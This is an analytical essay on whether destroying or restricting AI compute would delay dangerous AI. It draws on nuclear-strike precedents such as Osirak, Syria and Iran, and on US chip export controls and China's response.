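The main formula's most serious omission is better algorithms. If they cut the compute required to a third each year, a world whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year has effective growth of 7.5-fold. The act that cut compute growth to 1.5-fold then leaves effective growth at 4.5-fold, and it delays the danger by 2.3 years instead of 12. If we assume the danger is further away, so that it would still arrive in five years without the act, the delay rises only to 3.2 years. An enforcer who controls chips but not research therefore gets a small fraction of the delay that the simple formula predicts.

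People disagree about how much research would continue without the chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute. On that assumption, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. In the paper's illustrative scenario, AI that can do a month's work arrives four years later because of a slowdown. The result does not account for AI systems rapidly improving their own software without more chips, the possibility that most worries people who favour a pivotal act.

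*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that the benefit of better algorithms depends heavily on scale. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over a decade, but the gain may have been only 20-fold for a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ operations. Algorithmic progress is therefore less of a concern with someone who has a few chips in a basement than with a state that has 200,000 inside a mountain, because the state could train at a vastly larger scale.

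If losing most of the world's hardware slowed algorithmic progress from a factor of 3 a year to 1.5, the delay would be 6.2 years instead of 2.3. Nobody knows whether progress would slow that much, and even the present rate is uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models directly and found a median improvement of around tenfold a year, but its estimates ranged from 2 to 400, and it describes the method as quite unreliable.

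The formula also leaves out models that already exist. Destroying data centres doesn't delete copies that people have already stolen or downloaded, and those people don't have to repeat the training. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best downloadable models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. A hidden programme would start from nearly the best AI in the world, and could use its chips to improve it.

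Finally, the formula has no term for retaliation that ends enforcement, and a sudden end could be worse than the earlier two-year example suggests. That example assumed the enforcer had kept chip production low. If the enforcer instead banned dangerous training but let people keep buying chips for other uses, after five years there would be a hundred times as many chips as today, and the danger could follow almost as soon as the ban failed.

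Gan models a pause that two countries agree to. Both stop improving their AI, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier in secret. Two years later it would need only 5.74 months, although the gap in ability is the same. The other side has less and less time to notice and respond, so it has to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. An enforcer acting without consent would probably face higher monitoring costs than a treaty partner and so have less time.

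### Where the positions really differ

People who hold any of the four positions can accept this arithmetic, because they put different numbers into it. Which numbers are right depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Do the targets rebuild in secret? If they do, what matters is how many chips they hide and how quickly they can improve on them. The attacks on nuclear programmes in Iraq and Iran are the closest precedents.
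2. Does coercion speed up the race? Critch expects *h* to rise above *g*, while supporters of MAIM expect threats to push it below. US controls on chip exports to China give some evidence about milder coercion.
3. Does the actor survive retaliation? An enforcer who is beaten or deterred after two years gets 3.6 years of delay instead of 12. Yudkowsky's strong act depends on nobody being able to do this, and MAIM depends on the target not daring to.
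4. Can force hold without acceptance? People who think only accepted limits last doubt that anyone could hold growth at 1.5 for 17 years in countries that resent it.

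## Do attacked programmes come back in secret? Evidence from nuclear programmes

No state has yet attacked another's AI programme to stop it. (Iran struck data centres in the Gulf in 2026, but as part of a wider war.) The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes.

The explosive material in a nuclear bomb is either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A reactor turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, which chemists can then separate. To enrich uranium, engineers raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 from its natural 0.7% to about 90%. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check it.

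### What Israel destroyed in 1981

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started running. The attack lasted less than two minutes. It killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The bombs destroyed the containment vessel and the control room, as the CIA reported in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983).

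Iraq's leaders wanted a bomb. In 1975 Saddam Hussein publicly called the purchase of the reactor the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon (Dan Reiter, 2005, *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*). In December 1979 he ordered his scientists to build one.

But the reactor was badly suited to making plutonium for weapons. Iraq had asked France for a type that could have made enough for five to eight warheads a year, and France sold it a research reactor instead. The CIA thought this one could make about 1 kg of plutonium a year, the Iraqis 2 kg, the French 4 kg and the Israelis 8 kg. Even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg, so making enough for the first would have taken between seven and a half months and five years.

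Those estimates assume that nobody would have intervened. To divert enough plutonium for one bomb, the Iraqis would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. French technicians worked there every day, and the diversion would have used extra fuel that only France supplied. Reiter concludes that France would probably have noticed and cut off the fuel. Richard Betts writes in *The Osirak Fallacy* (2006) that Iraq also had not begun to build the plant it needed to separate plutonium on a significant scale.

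The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer goes further in a 2011 policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*. She argues that Iraq meant Osirak to teach its scientists skills they could use later in a better, uninspected reactor, and never meant it to make plutonium for weapons.

### The programme Iraq built afterwards

In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, who had been in prison since 1979. He told Jafar that Iraq needed something to deter Israel, and that the goal was now to build a weapon in secret. By Reiter's account, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jay Davis and David Kay, two of the UN inspectors who later uncovered the programme, also put the number of scientists at 7,000 in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), with another 20,000 workers and a cost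 of $5–10 billion.

If that growth took ten years, the scientific staff increased by about a third each year (17.5^0.1 ≈ 1.33). In the worked model, a hidden AI programme had to double every year to become dangerous in 13.3 years. Staff is only a rough measure of progress, but even Iraq's large expansion was slower than that.

Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was gone. Jafar advised Saddam, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." According to Reiter, the Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to scatter and disguise their facilities, and to build walls that would blow away in an explosion so the structure could be repaired quickly.

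The Iraqis also switched from plutonium to enriched uranium. They tried several methods but relied most on electromagnetic separation, in which a magnetic field bends a beam of uranium ions and the lighter isotope curves more sharply. The United States had used this method in the Second World War, but by the 1980s most experts thought it unpromising, which helped Iraq hide its work. Davis and Kay explain that Iraq could start from unclassified American data and buy parts that no export rule controlled.

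The early machines ran at Tuwaitha, the same research centre where Osirak had stood. IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha throughout, but they were responsible only for nuclear material Iraq had declared. Iraq then built a full-sized plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and began an identical one in northern Iraq.

Outsiders learned Tarmiya's purpose largely by luck. During the 1991 Gulf War, an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building, and hundreds of people rushed to carry equipment out of it. After the war a defector described the project. In June 1991 inspectors caught up with a convoy of about 100 trucks moving the machinery and photographed it while Iraqi security men fired at them.

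By then Tarmiya had 8 working separators out of a planned 70 and had made only about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of 4%. Davis and Kay judged that Iraq had been 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb.

### Did the raid delay an Iraqi bomb?

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), which draws on new Iraqi sources, found that the raid set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. The programme was grossly inefficient, yet after ten years Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon.

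Iraqi testimony on this point serves Iraq's interests. Jafar repeatedly told the inspectors that Iraq had obeyed every rule at Osirak, and Davis and Kay noted that such conversations had a "we hadn't cheated yet" flavour. They also reported that Iraq's real intentions for the reactor remained unknown. Iraq declared that its leaders decided to pursue enrichment only after the bombing. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, says that Iraqi scientists were already evaluating enrichment before the raid, and that Iraq had drawn up plans and bought a few items for another kind of reactor. Some of the secret programme might therefore have gone ahead without the raid.

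However, one piece of evidence doesn't depend on what Iraqis said later. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes a classified State Department assessment from August 1981, ten weeks after the raid. The department said the bombing had set Iraq back temporarily but might have increased its interest in eventually getting a bomb. In 1983, the CIA viewed the raid more favourably, calling it a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions.

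Reiter thinks Jeremy Tamsett makes the best case for the raid. Tamsett argued that the loss of Osirak pushed Iraq into enrichment, where it failed because of problems with supply, science and engineering. The raid also made France unwilling to rebuild the reactor. Others add that the delay only had to last until the Gulf War, after which inspectors dismantled the programme. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated the delay at up to 15 years.

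Reiter replies that Tamsett's estimate of 25 kg of plutonium a year from Osirak is far above most others. He thinks the French and the inspectors would have stopped Iraq from getting any significant amount. He also points out that in 1991 Iraq hadn't solved several design problems that any bomb would have posed, so it probably wouldn't have had one by then even with Osirak intact.

The disagreement is mostly about what would have happened without the raid. David Albright, a former inspector, estimated that Iraq's enrichment plants would have produced enough uranium for two bombs by 1995. If Osirak would otherwise have supplied enough plutonium by 1983, which is possible on the Israeli figures if nobody had stopped Iraq, the raid delayed the material by about twelve years. But if inspectors would have made Osirak useless, and Iraq would have started the same secret programme in 1985 out of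 frustration, the raid brought the material forward by about four years. Reiter's evidence about the reactor makes the twelve-year figure hard to believe, but nobody can know when, or whether, Iraq would have started a secret programme without the raid.

Either way, the raid didn't end the programme. Saddam invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and Betts thinks he might have had a nuclear weapon if he had waited another year. A coalition then defeated Iraq for reasons that had little to do with its nuclear programme, and the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. Even so, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* reports that inspectors learned of one crash programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. Iraq had begun it after invading Kuwait, using enriched uranium that was supposed to be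 under IAEA safeguards. A defender of the raid can fairly say that delay is valuable because something unexpected may happen, but nobody in 1981 could have planned on Saddam invading Kuwait before he had a nuclear weapon.

### Sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps catalogued every known attack on a nuclear facility since 1941, along with cases in which a government seriously considered attacking but didn't. They studied the consequences of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 and found that peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because the bombs often missed or the attackers didn't know where the important sites were.

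In one wartime case, the Allies attacked a plant in Norway that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear programme. A commando raid in 1942 failed. Fuhrmann writes that aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs in November 1943, setting production back by a few months, and that saboteurs finally sank a ferry carrying the heavy water away. Iran attacked Osirak in 1980, before Israel bombed it, but did only minor damage.

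The study's main limit is its small number of cases. Fuhrmann and Kreps's summary in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012) reports that only two of the attacks took place in peacetime, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. The finding about peacetime attacks therefore rests partly on the raid on Osirak, whose effect is disputed. Target selection may also skew the results, because attackers choose authoritarian states they have already fought, and such states may have stronger reasons than others to rebuild.

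Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that the attacks that delayed a programme came well before it was close to a bomb, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. Likewise, an attacker who bombed chip factories years before an intelligence explosion would have a better chance of causing delay than one who waited for it, but fewer people would accept the reason for the attack.

Thirteen years before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, they gave three reasons to expect less from an attack there. Iran had spread its facilities out, probably had some secret ones, and had enough experts of its own to rebuild without foreign help. A thesis described by History News Network similarly argues that the benefit of the Osirak attack came only once, because later targets were dispersed and hardened.

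### Syria and Stuxnet

In September 2007, Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building in secret at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Fuhrmann reports that the strike badly damaged the reactor and that Syria then bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. Fuhrmann also reports that few foreign leaders condemned Israel. Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018. Syria did not retaliate, and nobody has found evidence that it rebuilt.

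This is the best case for a quick strike. President George W. Bush had refused Israel's request that the United States bomb the Syrian reactor, because he expected an unannounced attack on a sovereign country to cause "severe blowback". Israel's own strike did not cause that. Silence may have helped, since Syria denied having a reactor and so could not easily justify retaliating for its loss. After Israel announced its strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, the United States suspended deliveries of fighter jets, although its attitude began to change within about a week, according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*.

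But Syria also had little to rebuild with. Foreigners had supplied the reactor, and the country fell into civil war in 2011. In 2025 the IAEA was still trying to clarify Syria's past nuclear work and was preparing another visit to the area. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, has claimed that neither Iraq nor Syria ever fully resumed its programme. That seems to be true of Syria, but The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* calls the claim about Iraq deeply misleading at best, given what Iraq did in the 1980s.

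Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief suggests that whether an attacked programme comes back depends on how advanced it was. A state that is just starting may decide that rebuilding costs too much, while a state that can already enrich uranium by itself has the skills to rebuild, and officials and scientists with a career interest in doing so. This fits Syria well but Iraq less so, since Iraq was also near the start in 1981. Saddam's oil money, his scientists and his fear of Israel may explain why Iraq rebuilt anyway.

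Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, sabotaged Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by making centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it, run at damaging speeds. The usual estimate is that it broke about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges (11%) in late 2009 and early 2010, and that Iran replaced them within months. Even if the plant had gone without them for a whole year, it would have lost only about six weeks of production (0.11 × 52), plus whatever time the staff spent looking for the cause.

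Inspectors stayed at Natanz after Stuxnet, so outsiders could watch Iran replace the broken centrifuges. The attackers gained little time, but they could see roughly how much. Supporters of MAIM would put this kind of covert sabotage on the lowest rungs of an escalation ladder, and this evidence suggests that using it once achieves little.

### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. Over twelve days, Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Five months later Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the attacks had "severely damaged" the programme (Iran International, *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons*, 2025). He said Iran would need time to rebuild its industry but still had the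 knowledge and material to make a few weapons.

The main worry is Iran's enriched uranium. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA puts the stock at 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the weapons-grade level of 90%. With further enrichment, it could supply as many as ten bombs. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have been unable to verify it since the bombing.

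Most of the uranium is probably still underground. ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate that 265–287 kg lie buried at Isfahan and up to 80 kg at Fordo, with the rest at Natanz. The uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so anyone who could get into the tunnels could move it without heavy vehicles. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening, though the site is under constant surveillance.

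The IAEA says it also does not know exactly where Iran's new enrichment plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats have said they believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, where much of the uranium enriched to 60% probably is as well.

On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump said that a major reason was to deny Iran the ability to develop nuclear weapons, although he has also insisted that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" the programme. If his stated reason was the real one, the attackers doubted that the effects of the first campaign would last a year.

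Yet Iran doesn't seem to have rebuilt what it lost. On 27 October 2026, Grossi told the Security Council that the IAEA had seen no activity since June 2025 to repair or reconstruct any of the damaged facilities, according to Associated Press' *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026).

People who favour force can therefore cite sixteen months without visible rebuilding, no known bomb, and the loss of an enrichment industry that Iran had built over decades. Braut-Hegghammer's brief warned that an attack on Iran could speed up its acquisition of a weapon, but so far there is no sign that this has happened. People who think force is self-defeating can cite the missing uranium, the plant that has not been located, and a second war within a year.

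Grossi's observation is weak evidence against secret rebuilding, because a government rebuilding in secret would avoid the sites that everyone is watching. If we start with a 50% chance that Iran is rebuilding somewhere, and assume that a secret rebuilder would leave the damaged sites alone nine times out of ten, seeing no repairs should lower our estimate only to about 47% (0.45 / 0.95). The lack of repairs is better evidence that Iran has not restored its old capacity, which would take large buildings and a lot of equipment.

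The Iraqi precedent also suggests that sixteen months is a short time. Iraq started exploring electromagnetic separation in 1982, within sixteen months of the Osirak raid, at a site inspectors visited, and the outside world did not find out for nine years. Iran is under far closer watch than Iraq was, and the United States offers up to $20 million for information about the Iranian programme. But Iran starts with uranium that needs only a little more enrichment, so it could use a much smaller secret plant.

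### What the loss of inspectors costs

Inspectors regained some access after the first war, but it did not last. In November 2025, the IAEA (2025) said that they had returned and checked many of the facilities the attacks had not hit. In July 2026, Rosemary DiCarlo, a UN under-secretary-general, told the Security Council that the agency had reported no verification in the field. Associated Press, which counts more strictly than the IAEA's statement suggests, lists the Bushehr power station as the only site inspected since June 2025, most recently in September 2026. Iran has let no inspectors into the bombed sites.

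Iran says it is withholding access because of the attacks. It told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities again, but that it would resume its obligations when conditions permit. According to Dawn, Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said the agency's loss of knowledge came after the United States and Israel had attacked sites under its safeguards. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany nevertheless demanded on 19 November that Iran restore access.

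Gharibabadi has an obvious interest in blaming the attackers, and Iran had hidden parts of its nuclear programme long before the attacks of 2025. It revealed an enrichment plant near Qom only in 2009, and the IAEA says it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. But he describes a real incentive. When a government tells inspectors where its plants are, it also tells anyone who might bomb them, and after an attack it has less reason to take that risk.

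An attacker that loses inspectors can't tell how long the delay will last, so it doesn't know when to act again. It may wait too long, as the world did with Iraq, or go to war over a programme that has stopped. The loss also makes a later agreement harder, since inspectors who return after two years must work out where 440.9 kg of uranium went before they can certify that none is missing. In Gan's model of an AI pause, doubling the cost of monitoring made an agreement not worth signing.

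Inspection also has limits. Reiter may be right that inspectors and French technicians would have caught Iraq taking plutonium from Osirak, but the inspectors who visited Tuwaitha missed an entire enrichment programme there. They could look only at what Iraq had declared. Inspectors would do better with the power to search undeclared sites, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give them. Iraq accepted such searches after it had lost a war, and even then it bulldozed rubble into buildings to mislead the inspectors.

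### What carries over to AI

Data centres and chip factories resemble enrichment plants. They are large, expensive and hard to move, they use a lot of electricity, and an attacker can find and destroy them. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so a country that depends on them is in something like Syria's position, with equipment it couldn't have made itself. China, with its own engineers and chip industry, is more like Iran.

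Even a very large site can be misidentified. Tarmiya had a 175-megawatt substation, fed by an underground power line, which could today run about 125,000 H100s at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling. In 1991 analysts first took the site for a possible centrifuge plant or missile factory. Satellites have improved enormously since then, which is one reason to believe Scher and colleagues' claim that intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre of that size. But Iraq used a method its enemies had stopped thinking about. An AI programme that lost its best chips might also turn to older ones, or to a way of training that needs fewer of them, and inspectors looking for today's data centres might not recognise it.

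The comparison between nuclear and AI programmes fails when it comes to what survives an attack. Knowledge survived in both Iraq and Iran, but a bomb also requires tens of kilograms of fissile material, which is slow to produce, and any that is buried or seized has to be made again. The IAEA can state how much Iran had to the nearest tenth of a kilogram.

Nothing in AI works quite like that. A training run produces a set of numbers called weights. At two bytes each, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. Anyone who has them can copy them in an afternoon, and an attacker who destroys the data centre can't know how many copies exist or where they are. An inspector can't count them either, because a laboratory that hands over one copy may have kept another.

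Chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. Running a copied model on a large scale or training a better one requires them, and inspectors can count them, so most proposals for enforcing limits on AI concentrate on chips. However, better algorithms keep reducing the computation that an AI needs, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same. Iraq spent ten years and billions of dollars on its second attempt and still had a plant to finish. A hidden AI programme could start from copied weights and would need fewer chips each year it went undiscovered.

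## Does coercion speed up the race? US chip controls and China's response

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China. These controls are much milder than destroying a rival's chips, but they are the closest real case of one state limiting another's AI development without its consent. They therefore offer some evidence on whether coercion makes a rival race harder, as Critch expects.

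The US chip controls differ greatly from a pivotal act. They destroy nothing, and Chinese companies can keep the chips they own and train whatever they like on them. Washington also didn't adopt the controls to prevent an AI catastrophe. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) cited national security when it extended them in November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the long-term aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the compute they need for frontier models, both military and civilian. The United States accepted no limit on its own AI in return.

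### Four years of changing rules

The first rules required a licence to sell China chips above certain speed thresholds, including Nvidia's best AI chips. They also covered the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia then designed the H800, an H100 with slower links to other chips, which Chinese companies could buy until a new rule restricted it in October 2023. In December 2024 the United States added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. This is stacked memory that supplies data fast enough to keep an AI chip from sitting idle.

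The US has loosened its controls as well as tightened them. In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. Four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), further easing followed President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in October 2025. That December, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, which computes about as fast as an H100 but has more memory, to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the proceeds.

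Chinese companies had also been able to rent restricted chips in other countries for four years before the rule of 19 November 2026. The rule requires exporters to get a licence to supply a data centre if they know it will provide companies based in China with more compute than roughly 760 H100s. It also requires licences for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which Washington suspects are smuggling routes.

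### How China responded

The Chinese state spent more on domestic chips. Its first national chip fund, set up in 2014, had 139 billion yuan, the second, in 2019, had 204 billion, and the third, in May 2024, had 344 billion (about $48 billion). The increase was slightly faster after the controls, with the third fund about 1.7 times the size of the second and the second about 1.5 times the size of the first, though these funds are only part of what Beijing and local governments spend.

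Smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) cites the chip research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, that is about 1.1 million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range. Smugglers also moved parts. Epoch AI estimates that about 510,000 of the 1.5 million AI chips Huawei will make in 2026 depend on foreign memory that the company had stockpiled or smuggled.

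Chinese engineers also learned to get more out of limited hardware. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s, and used 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage traffic over the slow links between chips. Huawei has designed its newest chip in two versions because fast memory is scarce. One version reads the prompt, which mostly takes computation, so it can use slower memory that is easier to get. Fast memory is reserved for the version that writes the answer, because it must fetch the model's weights repeatedly. All AI developers try to be efficient, so China would have made many such gains anyway, but these two responded directly to particular shortages.

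Beijing also retaliated through trade. In December 2024, a day after the memory rule, it banned sales to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In October 2025, ten days after Washington extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, Beijing announced sweeping export licensing requirements for rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. After the two presidents met, each side suspended its new rule for a year, the clearest sign that Chinese retaliation can get American controls relaxed. After the November 2026 rule, the Chinese foreign ministry complained of "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions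 on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports.

China also turned down chips it could have bought. In 2025 its regulators told companies to avoid some of the weaker chips Nvidia made for the Chinese market. In May 2026 the United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, but Forkast reports the deals stalled while the companies waited for clearance from their own government.

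### The case that the controls backfired

On one reading, the controls drove China to build its own AI chip industry when it would otherwise have bought chips from abroad. Chinese AI companies had mostly used Nvidia's chips, which were faster and came with better software. When that supply became unreliable, they ordered from Huawei, and their money pays for Huawei's next designs. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that the company expects its AI chip sales to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher, estimates that Chinese vendors will ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. It lists Chinese policy and the unstable supply of American chips among the causes.

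China may be able to make many more Huawei chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) a year if they used all their advanced capacity for this.

The gap between the two countries' models has also narrowed, so the controls haven't kept Chinese models far behind, if that was their aim. On cyber tasks, two recent downloadable Chinese models match closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026). Downloadable models were six to ten months behind through most of 2025. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in one evaluator's tests of web page coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's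 AI lead* (2026).

### The case that they slowed China

On the other reading, China would have built this industry whatever Washington did. Beijing set up its first chip fund in 2014, and a national plan a year later set targets for replacing foreign components. SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, was already making 7-nanometre chips by the summer of 2022, before the October controls. But some of the drive for self-reliance before 2022 was a response to American pressure. Before Beijing set up the second fund, the United States had cut off two Chinese telecoms companies, ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, from American suppliers.

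Chinese output also looks much smaller when measured in computing power instead of chips. Huawei's newest chip has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips will equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million for Nvidia's output in 2026. The computing power of chips sold worldwide grows 2.5-fold a year, so a 26-fold gap puts Huawei's output about three and a half years behind Nvidia's (ln 26 / ln 2.5).

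Memory accounts for most of the disagreement with SemiAnalysis, because a factory can make millions of dies that can't become finished chips without it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. Export controls also keep the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China, and Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own before 2030.

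The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figures, on which three million H200s equal about 3.4 years of Huawei's current output. The Council goes too far in adding that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. On Epoch AI's figures, a 33-fold rise would bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output, assuming that Nvidia's also grows 2.5-fold.

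The model gap may be wider than Kimi K3's launch suggested. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 did much worse than American models at exploiting software flaws. However, CAISI based K3's overall cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and gave it a wide margin of error. CAISI is not neutral about who is ahead, but its eight-month estimate is close to the British institute's upper estimate of seven.

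### Why the models are closer than the chips

Chinese models are four to eight months behind, while the country's largest AI chip designer is more than three years behind in output. Smuggled, rented and legally bought chips account for part of the difference between these two lags. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. If that estimate excludes all smuggled chips, the true share would be around 8%.

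Ideas also cross borders more easily than chips. American laboratories publish some of their methods, and a developer can train its model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. If he is right, part of China's progress depends on American progress, as it does in Gan's model.

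A single training run also takes far fewer chips than serving millions of users, so the shortage may limit how widely China can deploy a model more than how good the model is. The shortage would matter more if AI systems came to do most AI research, because a country with more chips could run more of them. The controls might then cause their largest delay when the danger was greatest, though nobody has tested this.

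### China without the controls

To choose between the two readings, we would need to know how many chips China would have bought without the controls, how much its government would have spent on domestic chips anyway, and whether Chinese companies would have used them. We can still estimate how many lost chips a backfire would have to make up for. Nvidia said in 2023 that China had been providing 20–25% of its data-centre sales. Suppose that without controls China would have bought a fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output, and that this fifth would have equalled 4.6 million H100s. Even if the controls created Huawei's whole AI chip business, they would have replaced those 4.6 million with Huawei's 0.88 million, plus whatever China smuggles, rents or buys from smaller Chinese makers.

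If those lost imports would have kept growing 2.5-fold a year, Huawei's output would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year (2.5 × 5.2^0.2) to catch up with them in five years. Its chip count rose 1.9-fold in 2026, and the count for all Chinese vendors rose 2.4-fold. Computing power may be growing faster than those counts because the chips are improving, but in the worked model a rival needed 3.95-fold growth to cancel out an act that destroyed 90% of all compute. On this evidence, the controls have left China with less compute than it would otherwise have had, and they will probably continue to do so for several years. It is much less clear whether they have delayed its best models by more than a few months.

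Even China's total compute is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute unless cloud providers have to identify their customers. An enforcer can't measure the delay it has caused without measuring its target's compute. The states that bombed Iran faced a similar problem when they lost the inspectors there.

The stalled H200 sales show another drawback of the controls. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, so the reluctance to buy presumably came from the Chinese government. Beijing may have learned from the controls not to depend on a supplier who can cut it off, or it may have wanted to protect Huawei all along. In either case, Washington could not restore China's dependence on American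 chips by offering to sell them again. Every chip factory that China builds also weakens a future American threat to cut off supplies and adds a site that inspectors would have to monitor under a treaty.

The United States has also wavered in its commitment to the controls. It tightened them, sold exceptions for a share of the revenue, and then tightened them again. The latest rule is costly for companies outside China, and SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since BIS issued it. These companies have a strong reason to lobby for exceptions. Anyone who had to maintain a block on AI development for thirty years would face the same pressure, probably with much more money at stake.

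### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to make itself safer make the other side less safe, so the other side responds, and both end up worse off even if neither wanted a conflict. The chip controls fit this pattern well. American officials fear what China might do with advanced AI, so they restrict its access to chips. Chinese officials see a rival trying to hold their country back, so they build factories that the rival can't control. American officials then see the factories as evidence that they were right to worry.

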